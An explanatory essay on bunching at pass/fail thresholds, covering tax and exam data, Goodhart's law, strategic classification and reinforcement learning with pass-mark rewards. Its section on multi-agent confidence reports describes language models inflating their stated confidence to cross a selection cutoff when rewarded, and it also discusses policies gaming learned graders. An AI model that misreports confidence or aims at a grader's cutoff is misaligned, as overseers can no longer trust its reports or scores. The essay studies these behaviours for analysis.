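# Whether learned systems adjust their outputs to land just past an evaluator's threshold

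## What it means to land just past a threshold

Schools, tax offices, regulators and scientific journals often turn a measurement into a yes-or-no decision at a fixed cutoff. People who know the cutoff sometimes adjust their results to land just on the right side of it, and economists have developed methods to measure how often this happens. The same question now arises for learned systems, which are computer programs that acquire their behaviour through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers grade these programs during training and again before release, and many of the grades are pass or fail.

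An exam is marked out of 100, and candidates need 70 to pass. This pass mark is a *threshold rule*, which turns a score into a yes-or-no decision at a fixed cutoff. The *evaluator* is the person, institution or program that applies the rule, here an examining board. The board cares about how well the candidate knows the subject, which is the *underlying quality*. It cannot observe this directly, so it measures a *score*, the mark out of 100. A candidate who scores 73 passes with a *margin* of three marks.

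Now suppose a thousand people sit the exam. The number of people on each mark should normally change gradually, with perhaps 20 on each from 68 to 71. The board instead finds 10 people on 68, 6 on 69, 38 on 70 and 26 on 71. The surplus of 24 people on 70 and 71 is called *bunching*, an excess of results just on the favoured side of the threshold compared with a smooth distribution. The shortfall of 24 on 68 and 69 is called *missing mass*, the matching shortage just on the unfavoured side.

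To land "just past" a threshold means to land just on its favoured side, which can be above or below it. Speed limits, pollution limits and tax brackets favour people who stay below them. In Pakistan's income tax of 2006 to 2008, crossing a bracket cutoff raised the tax rate on a person's entire income, so someone who earned slightly more than the cutoff took home less than someone who earned exactly that amount. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined the records of every personal income tax filer in the country and found that self-employed filers bunched sharply below every cutoff, with fewer than expected above it.

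### Three routes to a 70

*Steering* means changing a result on purpose because one knows or guesses where the threshold lies. A student who works out that she needs 70, revises until she can get it and then stops is steering. So is a student who scores 68 and, without learning anything more, talks the marker into finding two more marks. Kleven and Waseem could partly separate real changes, like the first student's, from changes in the reported figure alone by comparing the income that wage earners declared for tax with the wages their employers reported. They estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a change in actual earnings and not just in what they declared.

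*Selection* means producing many results and keeping or reporting only those that pass. For example, candidates might be allowed to resit the exam as often as they like, while the board records only the pass. If a candidate's knowledge is worth 65 marks and luck moves her mark up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, she reaches the pass mark of 70 in about one sitting out of six, and half of her passes fall between 70 and 72. She prepares and answers the same way every time, and she need not know the pass mark. The recorded marks of many such candidates will still cluster just past 70.

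*Training* is the remaining route to landing just past a threshold. For example, a pupil might take a mock exam every week and hear only "pass" or "fail", never his mark or the cutoff, which is 70. He keeps the habits that came before a pass and drops those that came before a fail. After a year his habits produce passes. A 71 and a 90 both counted as a pass, so he may well score not far above 70, although he has never aimed at that number.

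All of these routes can produce the same hump in the same place, so a count of marks can't show which one caused it. The standard statistical check, which McCrary set out in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, looks for a jump in the density of scores at the cutoff. As he expected, McCrary found a jump in roll-call votes inside the US House of Representatives but not in popular elections to it. A jump shows that something happened at the cutoff, but on an exam it could come from markers being lenient with borderline candidates or from those candidates resitting.

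The pattern of missing marks below the pass mark of 70 can help distinguish resits from lenient marking. If everyone resits until they pass, failing marks disappear across the whole range, whereas markers who only raise near misses leave a gap just at 68 and 69. But this evidence is weak, because people who fail by one mark may be much keener to resit than people who fail by thirty, and then resits also leave a narrow gap.

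Even when steering is the agreed explanation for a pile-up, its size is hard to interpret. Kleven and Waseem point out that at a milder kind of tax cutoff, where only the rate on additional income rises, people who respond strongly but face large obstacles, such as inattention or the cost of changing jobs, can bunch exactly as much as people who respond weakly and face no obstacles. In the published version of their study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), they report that most taxpayers in the income ranges where they would have been better off earning less did not react at all. A small pile-up is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is small.

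### Goodhart's law and its variants

The idea that a score loses its meaning once something depends on it is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of an earlier paper, Goodhart (1984) examined the UK authorities' troubled experience with the system of monetary control they had adopted in 1971. Central banks in this period targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, but the relationship then broke down. Goodhart's 1975 formulation, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account that appears to be his, published on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a conference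 in Sydney, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The remark leaves open why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms, and their formal setting happens to be a threshold rule. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so accepts every case in which M is at least some cutoff c. With knowledge as G, the mark as M and 70 as c, the variants look like this:

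- *Regressional*: the people who clear 70 include more lucky candidates than unlucky ones, so as a group they know somewhat less than their marks suggest.
- *Extremal*: a college that raises its cutoff to 98 may admit mainly people who memorised old papers, among whom marks no longer track knowledge the way they did in the ordinary range.
- *Causal*: the board orders schools to drill exam technique, which raises marks through a channel that does not run through knowledge of the subject.
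- *Adversarial*: candidates who want the certificate and do not share the board's aim learn what the board measures and arrange to score 70 by whatever means is cheapest.

Steering is either the causal or the adversarial variant, depending on who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades. If the teacher is the regulator, they count this as causal, because the regulator has set the metric directly and cut its link to the goal. They count it as adversarial if the teacher is a separate agent with other interests.

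Selection requires only the regressional variant. In its simplest model, the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, which is enough to explain the resitting candidate. Her recorded pass averages between 72 and 73 while her knowledge stays at 65. The difference is luck, because the rule records only a passing score. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional variant the most benign of the mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the measure and the goal differ.

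Manheim and Garrabrant's categories can overlap because they define the regressional and extremal variants by their statistics but the adversarial variant by the presence of another agent. A candidate who resits because she wants the certificate is an agent responding to an incentive, so they would classify her case as adversarial, specifically a "non-causal cobra effect", even though the mechanism is ordinary luck plus filtering. The mechanism matters more than the category for determining whether anyone aimed at 70.

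*Goodhart Taxonomy* also contains a useful test. The causal variant disappears if one only selects cases that happen to have a high score, instead of acting to make the score high. If nobody knew that an exam would count, luck would still partly explain why some people scored 70, but drilling or a friendly marker would not. Comparing scores from before and after a threshold takes effect can therefore isolate the part of the scores that comes from intervention.

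The extremal variant is less relevant to landing just past a threshold. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the danger of optimising so hard that one leaves the range of typical outcomes, and a 71 is a typical mark. Much of the formal work on Goodhart's law concerns this stronger optimisation. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the correlation between measure and goal changes as optimisation of the measure continues. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law holds depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Someone who stops at 70 stays within the typical range, unless 70 is higher than candidates normally score.

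### How a learned system gets its habits

A learned system consists of a fixed calculation and a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a question, a language model uses its parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next word, draws a word according to those probabilities, and repeats this until it has an answer. A system's *policy* is its rule for choosing outputs, described by the probability of each output. Training changes the policy by changing the parameters.

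Reinforcement learning can train a system without showing it correct answers. The system produces an output, and a *verifier* (a program or another model) checks it and assigns a number called a *reward*. The training software then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. A *pass-mark reward* is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it does not. If the pass mark for an essay is 70, essays worth 70 and 95 both receive 1, and an essay worth 69 receives 0.

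A large model has billions of parameters, far too many to adjust one at a time by trial and error. The software calculates a *gradient* instead. For each parameter, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the average reward, and how steeply. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability of output $y$, and $R(y)$ for its reward. The average reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, and its gradient is

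$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last factor is the change to the parameters that would make $y$ more likely. The formula weights that change by $y$'s reward and averages over outputs from the current policy. The software adjusts the parameters slightly in the resulting direction, the system produces a new batch of outputs, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. With a pass-mark reward, $J$ is the probability of passing. Developers often subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy departs from the model that training started from.

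The system in this loop doesn't need any information about the number 70. The cutoff is in the verifier, and only ones and zeros reach the update. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection pressure can work by shifting probabilities instead of discarding cases outright, and they give the example of evolution, where each generation descends from the survivors of the last. Reinforcement learning closely resembles this. A candidate who resits the exam a hundred times still has knowledge worth 65 marks, but a hundred updates change the policy itself. If the filter is removed, a pile-up due to selection disappears, but one due to training remains.

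Learned systems can also steer their outputs toward a cutoff. A language model may find the cutoff stated in its instructions, or it may use an *inferred threshold*, a cutoff it has guessed from context or feedback. Garrabrant suggests keeping a measure secret as a partial defence against people who game it, but secrecy protects against steering only until someone guesses the cutoff, and it does nothing about selection or training. The routes can also combine, since training will reinforce aiming at the cutoff if outputs produced that way pass more often.

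Researchers have made this distinction between drifting and aiming before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers policies trained against a learned grader and gives answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. If good answers tend to be long, the grader may come to reward length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no better, without anyone having to intend it. The paper reserves the term adversarial Goodhart for a policy that actively manipulates its grader. Its authors judged the models in their experiments too weak to do this, but thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be able to.

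For learned systems, the evidence has to show whether outputs cluster at the threshold and whether the system represents where the threshold lies and uses that information to aim. Either can be true without the other. A system's scores can cluster at a pass mark of 70 because training left them there, while a system that represents the cutoff but cannot control its score precisely may aim for 78 and produce no visible cluster. Counting outputs near the threshold can therefore only measure clustering. To test for aiming, an experimenter can leave the trained system unchanged, tell it that the pass mark is now 80, and see whether its scores move.

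## What theory says a person who knows the threshold will do

An experimenter who moves the pass mark to see whether scores follow needs a prediction of where someone who is aiming would land. Economists and computer scientists have worked out such predictions for people who know the cutoff, or roughly know it, and who weigh the cost of reaching it against the gain from passing. (Training can lead to the same place without any weighing.)

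Suppose a candidate would score $x$ with no special effort. Each extra mark costs her $c$, perhaps in hours of revision or in pleading with the marker. Passing is worth $B$ to her, and a 90 is worth no more than a bare pass. If the cutoff is $T$, she should either stay at $x$ or add just enough marks to reach $T$, which costs $c(T-x)$. Going beyond $T$ makes no sense, because every further mark costs $c$ and brings nothing. She therefore moves if $c(T-x)\le B$, or equivalently if

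$$x \ge T-\frac{B}{c}.$$

Suppose the pass mark is 70, a pass is worth 10 units of effort to each candidate, and each extra mark takes 2 units. A candidate who would naturally score 67 puts in 6 units to reach 70. A candidate at 64 would need 12, so she stays where she is. A candidate at 65 would need exactly 10, and I assume she moves. Everyone from 65 to 69 then moves to exactly 70. If 20 people would naturally have landed on each mark, 120 people score 70 and nobody scores from 65 to 69. If the exam board announces a new pass mark of 80, the same rule predicts 120 people on 80, nobody from 75 to 79, and nothing unusual at 70.

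The width of the gap depends on the stakes and on how much effort each extra mark takes. If a lenient marker reduces that effort to 1 unit per mark, it becomes worth moving for candidates from 60 up, but they still land on 70. They also land there if effort isn't proportional to the marks gained, as long as each further mark takes some effort. Real distributions are less tidy, partly because many people who would gain from moving stay where they are, as most of Pakistan's taxpayers did.

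### A margin for bad luck

Few candidates can choose their score exactly. Suppose the candidate prepares for a target of $70+m$, and luck on the day then moves her mark up or down along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Her chance of passing is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $m/\sigma$, and her expected payoff is

$$B\,\Phi(m/\sigma)-c\,(70+m-x).$$

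She should stop at the point where one more mark of preparation adds exactly as much to her expected gain as it costs. Writing $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve, this happens where

$$\frac{B\,\varphi(m/\sigma)}{\sigma}=c.$$

With $B=10$, $c=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the equation becomes $\varphi(m)=0.2$, which gives a margin of about 1.2 marks. It also has a solution at −1.2, but her expected payoff has a local minimum there. Uncertainty therefore leads people to aim above the threshold. In this example, she aims at 71.2 and passes 88% of the time.

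When marks are uncertain, a candidate with a natural score of 70.5 also revises, though they had no reason to when marks were certain. Fewer people try at the bottom of the range, because the target is further away and success is no longer guaranteed. The lowest natural score at which revising is worthwhile rises from 65 to about 66.8.

Luck also spreads the recorded marks around 71.2, so the number of people on each mark changes smoothly through 70. McCrary's check for a jump at the cutoff would find none, even though every candidate was aiming just above it.

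Making a pass worth 100 instead of 10 only doubles the best margin, from 1.2 marks to 2.4. More luck can shrink the margin. At the original stakes, it peaks at about 1.2 marks as luck increases, and once the standard deviation of luck exceeds 2 marks, an extra mark of preparation is never worth the effort.

The same equation covers a candidate who controls her score perfectly but is unsure where the cutoff is. If she believes it follows a bell curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 1, she again aims at 71.2, but now she hits it exactly. A thousand candidates with the same belief would pile up at 71.2, even though there is no cutoff there. We would therefore expect candidates who infer a threshold to pile up slightly past it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people in this position, who may not fully understand the rule they will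 be judged by and who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability.

### The evaluator's best reply

So far the board's cutoff has been fixed, but a board that expects candidates to respond can choose a different one. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes them only if he can get accepted for a cost below 2. Jury wants her decisions to be right about Contestant's original features.

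Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The price of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of the extra 50. For costs of this kind, which they call separable, they show that Jury can do as well with a threshold as with any more elaborate rule. She only has to raise the threshold to allow for what Contestant is willing to spend.

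In the exam, the board should raise the cutoff from 70 to 75. Candidates with natural scores from 70 to 74 will find it worthwhile to raise their marks to 75, and candidates at 69 or below won't. The board then passes exactly the people it wanted to pass. There is still a large pile-up of marks, now at 75, but everyone in it is qualified. Bunching therefore doesn't prove that candidates have fooled the evaluator, who may have planned for it.

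Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, for example by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little. They also prove that, for arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats the global optimum as intractable.

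The higher cutoff makes honest candidates spend more to pass. Someone with a natural score of 70 used to pass without spending anything. She now has to spend 10 to reach 75, which is everything that passing is worth to her. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average, across qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to pass, whether or not they actually spend it. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an evaluator who gains accuracy by accounting for gaming always increases this burden.

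An evaluator can also raise the cutoff only partway. With a cutoff of 72, the board wrongly passes candidates from 67 to 69, but the qualified candidate at 70 spends only 4. Milli and colleagues argue that the right compromise depends on the setting; an aid organisation does not want disaster victims to spend heavily on proving their need. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the cutoff gradually, because people take time to learn how a rule works. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

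The burden falls unequally if some people need more effort to gain each mark. Suppose a mark takes one group of candidates 4 units of effort instead of 2, perhaps because they can't afford a tutor. They can add only two and a half marks, so those with natural scores from 70 to 72 fail at a cutoff of 75, although they are as qualified as the richer candidates who pass. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap in burden between such groups never shrinks as the cutoff rises.

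In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff would burden the Black borrowers more. The estimate of this burden used real scores but assumed how hard each point is to gain, and it did not measure what borrowers actually did to raise their scores.

### When the extra marks are real

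In Hardt and colleagues' model, every change counts as gaming because Jury cares only about the features Contestant started with. A school doesn't think of revision as gaming. If a candidate at 67 learns enough to score 70, that improvement is a success for the board.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator can get people to put in the kind of effort she wants. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework scores. Studying raises both scores, while cheating on the test or looking up homework answers online raises only one.

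Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and his homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score only and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework score only. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the teacher weights the two scores equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to his grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5, so he studies.

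If the tricks add 5 points instead of 3, no weighting of the scores will get the student to study. Splitting an hour between the tricks adds 2.5 points to each score, which is more than an hour of studying adds to either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no sensible grading scheme can get a student to study if he can improve his visible results by switching to unwanted effort, and that a simple weighted sum is enough if he can't.

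Their students always want a higher score and use all the effort they have. This assumption doesn't fit a strict pass mark, because a student who has done enough to pass has no reason to continue. Even if the pass mark makes studying the easiest way to add marks, students will study only enough to reach the cutoff, plus a margin for bad luck. Making gaming harder changes how students reach a pass mark of 70, but doesn't give them a reason to aim for 90.

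### Choosing the test instead of the score

A person who controls how evidence is gathered can also end up exactly at a threshold without changing or misreporting any result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but he must report the outcome in full, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

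Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt for 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. When the judge sees that result, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, although the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

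The prosecutor aims exactly for the cutoff because, as in the exam, going above it gains him nothing. If the judge were more than 50% sure on seeing "guilty", he could let that result cover a few more innocent people and she would still convict. In general, if $\mu$ is the share of defendants who are guilty and the judge convicts when her belief in guilt is at least $t$, he can get at most $\mu/t$ of all defendants convicted, as long as $\mu$ is below $t$.

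The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, but she would also be right 70 times out of 100 if she acquitted everyone. If she could commit to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 75%, the prosecutor would have to choose a more informative investigation. She would then convict 40 people, 10 of them innocent, and be right 90 times out of 100. This is the same remedy as raising the exam's cutoff to 75, and it requires her to refuse convictions that she would think justified after seeing the evidence.

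The prosecutor's result depends on knowing the judge's cutoff. If he aims for a belief of 50% but she needs 60%, she acquits everyone. If he aims for 60% and she needs only 50%, he still gets half of the defendants convicted. Aiming too low loses him far more convictions than aiming too high, so a prosecutor who is unsure should leave a margin, like the candidate who fears bad luck. In a model of a judge who especially dislikes wrongful convictions, Robertson finds that persuasion can work even when the dislike is extreme, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate it.

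A prosecutor may also have to infer the share of defendants who are guilty from past decisions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which he knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The guilty share could then be anywhere from 20% to almost 70%. It is 20% if each convicted defendant was 50% likely to be guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent. It is almost 70% if everyone convicted was guilty and each acquitted defendant was just under 50% likely to be guilty.

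### Hiding or blurring the cutoff

Keeping the cutoff secret stops candidates from aiming for it only if they are unsure enough about where it is. With less uncertainty, they overshoot. Suppose candidates think the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 68 and 72. Each extra mark in that range adds 1/4 to the probability of passing, which is worth 2.5 to them, more than the 2 they give up to earn it. Everyone who moves therefore goes all the way to 72. If candidates instead think the cutoff could be anywhere between 67 and 73, each mark adds only 1/6, worth about 1.7, and nobody moves.

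Candidates would have the same incentives if the board published a lottery in which the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at 67 to certainty at 73. Nobody would waste effort gaming the exam, but a third of candidates scoring 69 would pass and a third of those scoring 71 would fail. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends Hardt and colleagues' game to rules of this kind, under which Jury publishes a probability of acceptance for each person.

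Unlike a secret cutoff, the lottery still works once everyone understands it. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a secret rule by watching whom it accepts. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

Secrecy can also backfire on an evaluator who has already allowed for gaming. Suppose the board secretly raises the cutoff to 75, expecting qualified candidates to prepare enough to reach it, but the candidates are convinced it is 74. Everyone with a natural score from 70 to 73 prepares for exactly 74, those already at 74 do nothing, and all of them fail. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that small differences between the real rule and the candidates' estimate of it can "blow up" the evaluator's error.

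Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study secrecy about how tasks are rewarded rather than about where the threshold lies. Their worker has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. If he knows how the employer will reward each task, he concentrates on the easy one. If he doesn't know which task will bring the larger reward, and dislikes risk, he has a reason to work on both. The uncertainty burdens him, but Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the opaque scheme is still better for the employer than a transparent one.

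An evaluator can also publish a rule that relies less on the score. In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a decision-maker such as a lender chooses how much weight to give to data that people can manipulate. A lower weight gives them less reason to manipulate, so the data become more informative. The best policy therefore gives the data less weight than their predictive value justifies. The lender will find this policy difficult to keep up, because it will see from its own records that more weight would have produced better decisions. The policy also depends on applicants responding to this lender in particular. If there are hundreds of lenders, one lender's policy will hardly change what applicants do.

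### Charging for exaggeration

Another approach is to keep the cutoff sharp and penalize people for overstating their case. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in groups of language models that work on the same problem. Each model proposes an answer and reports its confidence that the answer is relevant. A coordinator uses only the answers with the highest reported confidence, two out of six in the experiments. A model that gains from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate, and the cutoff is the lowest confidence that would get it chosen.

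A standard way to encourage honest probabilities is the *Brier score*, here $1-(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer proves relevant and 0 if it doesn't. When the score is the only reward, the best report is one's true belief, and overstating it by $d$ lowers the expected score by $d^2$. But suppose getting chosen is worth $b$ and the Brier score has weight $\eta$. Exaggerating by enough to cross the cutoff then pays whenever

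$$b>\eta d^2.$$

A model that is 0.03 short of the cutoff loses only 0.0009 points, at a weight of 1, by closing the gap. However heavy the weight, a model close enough to the cutoff will gain by crossing it. Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative that takes back the benefit of being chosen and deducts from each chosen model whatever the others lose because it was chosen. It then rewards relevant answers and accurate confidence, based on random audits. Under their assumptions, honesty is the only best strategy.

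To compare these rules, they generated 50 artificial cases with beliefs within 0.035 of a fixed cutoff and calculated the report with the highest expected payoff in each. Among the cases that started below the cutoff and could cross it, the best report crossed it in 100% when only selection mattered, 28% when a Brier score was added, and 0% under their own mechanism. These reports show what a perfect maximiser would do, and no language model chose them.

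The 28% is also hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues do not clearly state the scale behind it. Elsewhere in the paper, selection is worth 1 and the Brier score has a weight of 1. With those values, crossing the threshold would have been worthwhile in every one of these cases, so the calculation must have used a different scale. The 0% is based on the assumption that the coordinator knows exactly how much selection is worth. In a separate simulation with a 5% error in that value, their mechanism reproduced the honest selection in only 46.5% of cases.

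In the same paper, models did choose some reports freely. Zhou and colleagues gave two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro their own earlier answers, evidence and confidence on 200 web-search queries, then asked for a final confidence under different announced rewards. In another experiment, the models could look up the expected payoff of every possible report before choosing one. The table shows what share of the reports that started below the cutoff crossed it.

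| How the report came about | Selection only | Brier score added | Zhou and colleagues' mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated as optimal, artificial cases | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Chosen by a model, no calculator | 95.8% | 51.6% | not tested |
| Chosen by a model with a table of payoffs | not tested | 75.3% | 0.8% |

When the researchers asked again without any reward, none of the models' reports crossed the threshold. The answers and evidence were the same each time, so the difference came from the announced reward. The rates in different rows are not directly comparable because the cases and the information available differed.

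It is less clear whether the models aimed to land just past the threshold. When selection was the only reward, they raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with the unrewarded reports. A model that exaggerates freely whenever confidence is rewarded would cross the threshold as often as one that works out where it is and stops just past it, so the crossing rate doesn't show which the models were doing.

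## Field data on schools, firms and manufacturers at known thresholds

Zhou and colleagues could ask a model for its confidence with and without a reward and compare the two, but researchers who study schools or companies usually see only the final results. To find out how many people adjusted their results to get past a threshold, they have to estimate what the results would have been if nobody had.

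### How to count the people who moved

The method comes from research on taxes. Emmanuel Saez used it in 2010 to study how Americans respond to tax rates, and Kleven and Waseem adapted it for Pakistan's tax brackets. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews its spread to other fields. It distinguishes *notches*, where the outcome itself jumps, as at a pass mark, from *kinks*, where only the reward for each further step changes.

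Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70 and the board records these results:

| Mark | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 116 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 310 | 144 | 148 |
| Smooth curve | 116 | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 | 136 | 140 | 144 | 148 |

A researcher first sets aside the marks that the threshold may have affected, here 66 to 70, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. A straight line is enough because the number of candidates rises by 4 with each mark. She extends the line across the marks she set aside, which gives the second row, and subtracts these predicted numbers from the actual ones. Mark 70 has 170 more candidates than predicted, and marks 66 to 69 have 170 fewer than the predicted 520, so about a third of those candidates moved to 70.

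The number of extra scores at 70 should equal the number missing from other scores, because everyone who moved to 70 would otherwise have had a different score. If the numbers don't match, the analyst may have excluded the wrong range of scores, or the threshold may have led some people to skip the exam.

Real distributions need a more flexible curve. Let $C_s$ be the number of people on mark $s$, and $R$ the range of marks set aside. Researchers usually fit

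$$C_s=\sum_{q=0}^{Q}\beta_q s^q+\sum_{j\in R}\gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[s=j]+\varepsilon_s.$$

The first sum is the smooth curve, a polynomial of degree $Q$. The second sum gives each mark in $R$ its own adjustment $\gamma_j$, so that anything unusual about that mark doesn't distort the curve. In the example, $\gamma_{70}$ is 170 and $\gamma_{69}$ is −76. The last term is the remaining error.

The count is reliable only if the threshold doesn't affect results outside $R$. This assumption can fail when people face the same threshold every year. A taxpayer who turns down a raise to stay below a bracket starts the next year on a lower salary, so the bracket can distort incomes well below it. McCrary's test for a jump avoids some of this problem because it only fits separate curves to the two sides of the cutoff and checks whether they meet there. But it doesn't estimate how many people moved or where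 they came from.

### Teachers who raised near misses

The Regents exams, which high-school students in New York State take to graduate, provide some of the clearest evidence of what happens at a threshold. Marks run from 0 to 100. Students needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the basic diploma, and the state later raised this to 65. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers and had charts showing how raw points converted into final marks. Students did not have the charts, so they could hardly aim for exactly 65.

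In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,629,910 of these exams, which 514,632 New York City students took between the school years 2003–04 and 2009–10. They used only each student's first attempt at a subject, so resits can't explain the results.

State rules required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored from 60 to 64, and principals could order the same for papers from 50 to 54. Dee and colleagues therefore knew in advance where teachers were likely to intervene. They left those scores out and fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the rest of the distribution. The excess of scores just above the cutoffs was similar in size to the shortfall just below them. They estimate that teachers lifted 5.7% of all core exams over a cutoff, or about 44% of the papers that would otherwise have fallen just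 short.

How far past the cutoff these papers landed depended on how finely teachers could adjust the score. In maths and science, teachers could add partial credit in small steps, and almost all of the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more point on an essay usually added four marks, so a 63 became a 67 and the excess was spread over several marks above the cutoff. A cluster of scores a few marks past a threshold can therefore come from someone who aimed at the threshold but could only change the score in large steps.

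Honest mistakes probably do not explain the changes made in the second marking, because correcting them would lower some marks as well as raise others, and would not stop at 65. In the English papers, teachers also appear to have left a paper alone when one extra essay point would not produce a pass. Adding a point to a paper on 60 brings it to 64, which is still a fail. If teachers had been correcting mistakes, some papers would have moved from 60 to 64 and partly refilled that mark, but Dee and colleagues found that 64 was if anything emptier than the marks below it.

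The city's younger pupils took tests with important cutoffs too, but the state marked those centrally, and their results ran smoothly through the cutoffs.

#### What happened when the marking rules changed

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the Regents results. In May, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring near misses. New York City then introduced central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers, at some of its high schools in 2012 and extended it to all of them by June 2013. The table shows Dee and colleagues' estimates of the share of near misses at the 65 cutoff that teachers raised.

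| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: re-scoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013: central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The 0.4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The city did not assign schools to the trial at random, but the two groups had similar earlier test results, and the 2012 difference between them is hard to explain by anything except who did the marking. The pile-up disappeared once students' own teachers no longer controlled the marks, although the pass mark was still 65 and students wanted to pass as much as before.

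As the state phased out 55 as a graduation requirement in favor of 65 during these years, the pile-up of scores at 55 shrank and the one at 65 grew. This is close to an experiment that tests whether scores follow a newly announced pass mark, although the change was gradual and nobody ran it as an experiment.

The students whose marks were raised knew no more than before. Dee and colleagues estimated how the higher marks affected them by comparing the outcomes of near-miss and higher-scoring students before and after the reforms. A raised mark increased a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for the most advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Many students would otherwise have studied and retaken the exam, so a raised mark reduced the chance of scoring 75 or more within two years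 by about 14 points. Raising their marks therefore led some students to learn less.

### Heavier cars and slower chips

Manufacturers can redesign a product to meet a threshold when they can't just report a better number because an official may weigh or test it.

Japan's fuel-economy targets drop in steps as a car's weight rises. Under the schedule in force when the data begin, the target fell from 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg to 10.5 for a car of exactly 1,520 kg. Each carmaker had to meet an average target across the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step made the whole fleet's target easier to reach. The steps were public, and carmakers could control weight precisely.

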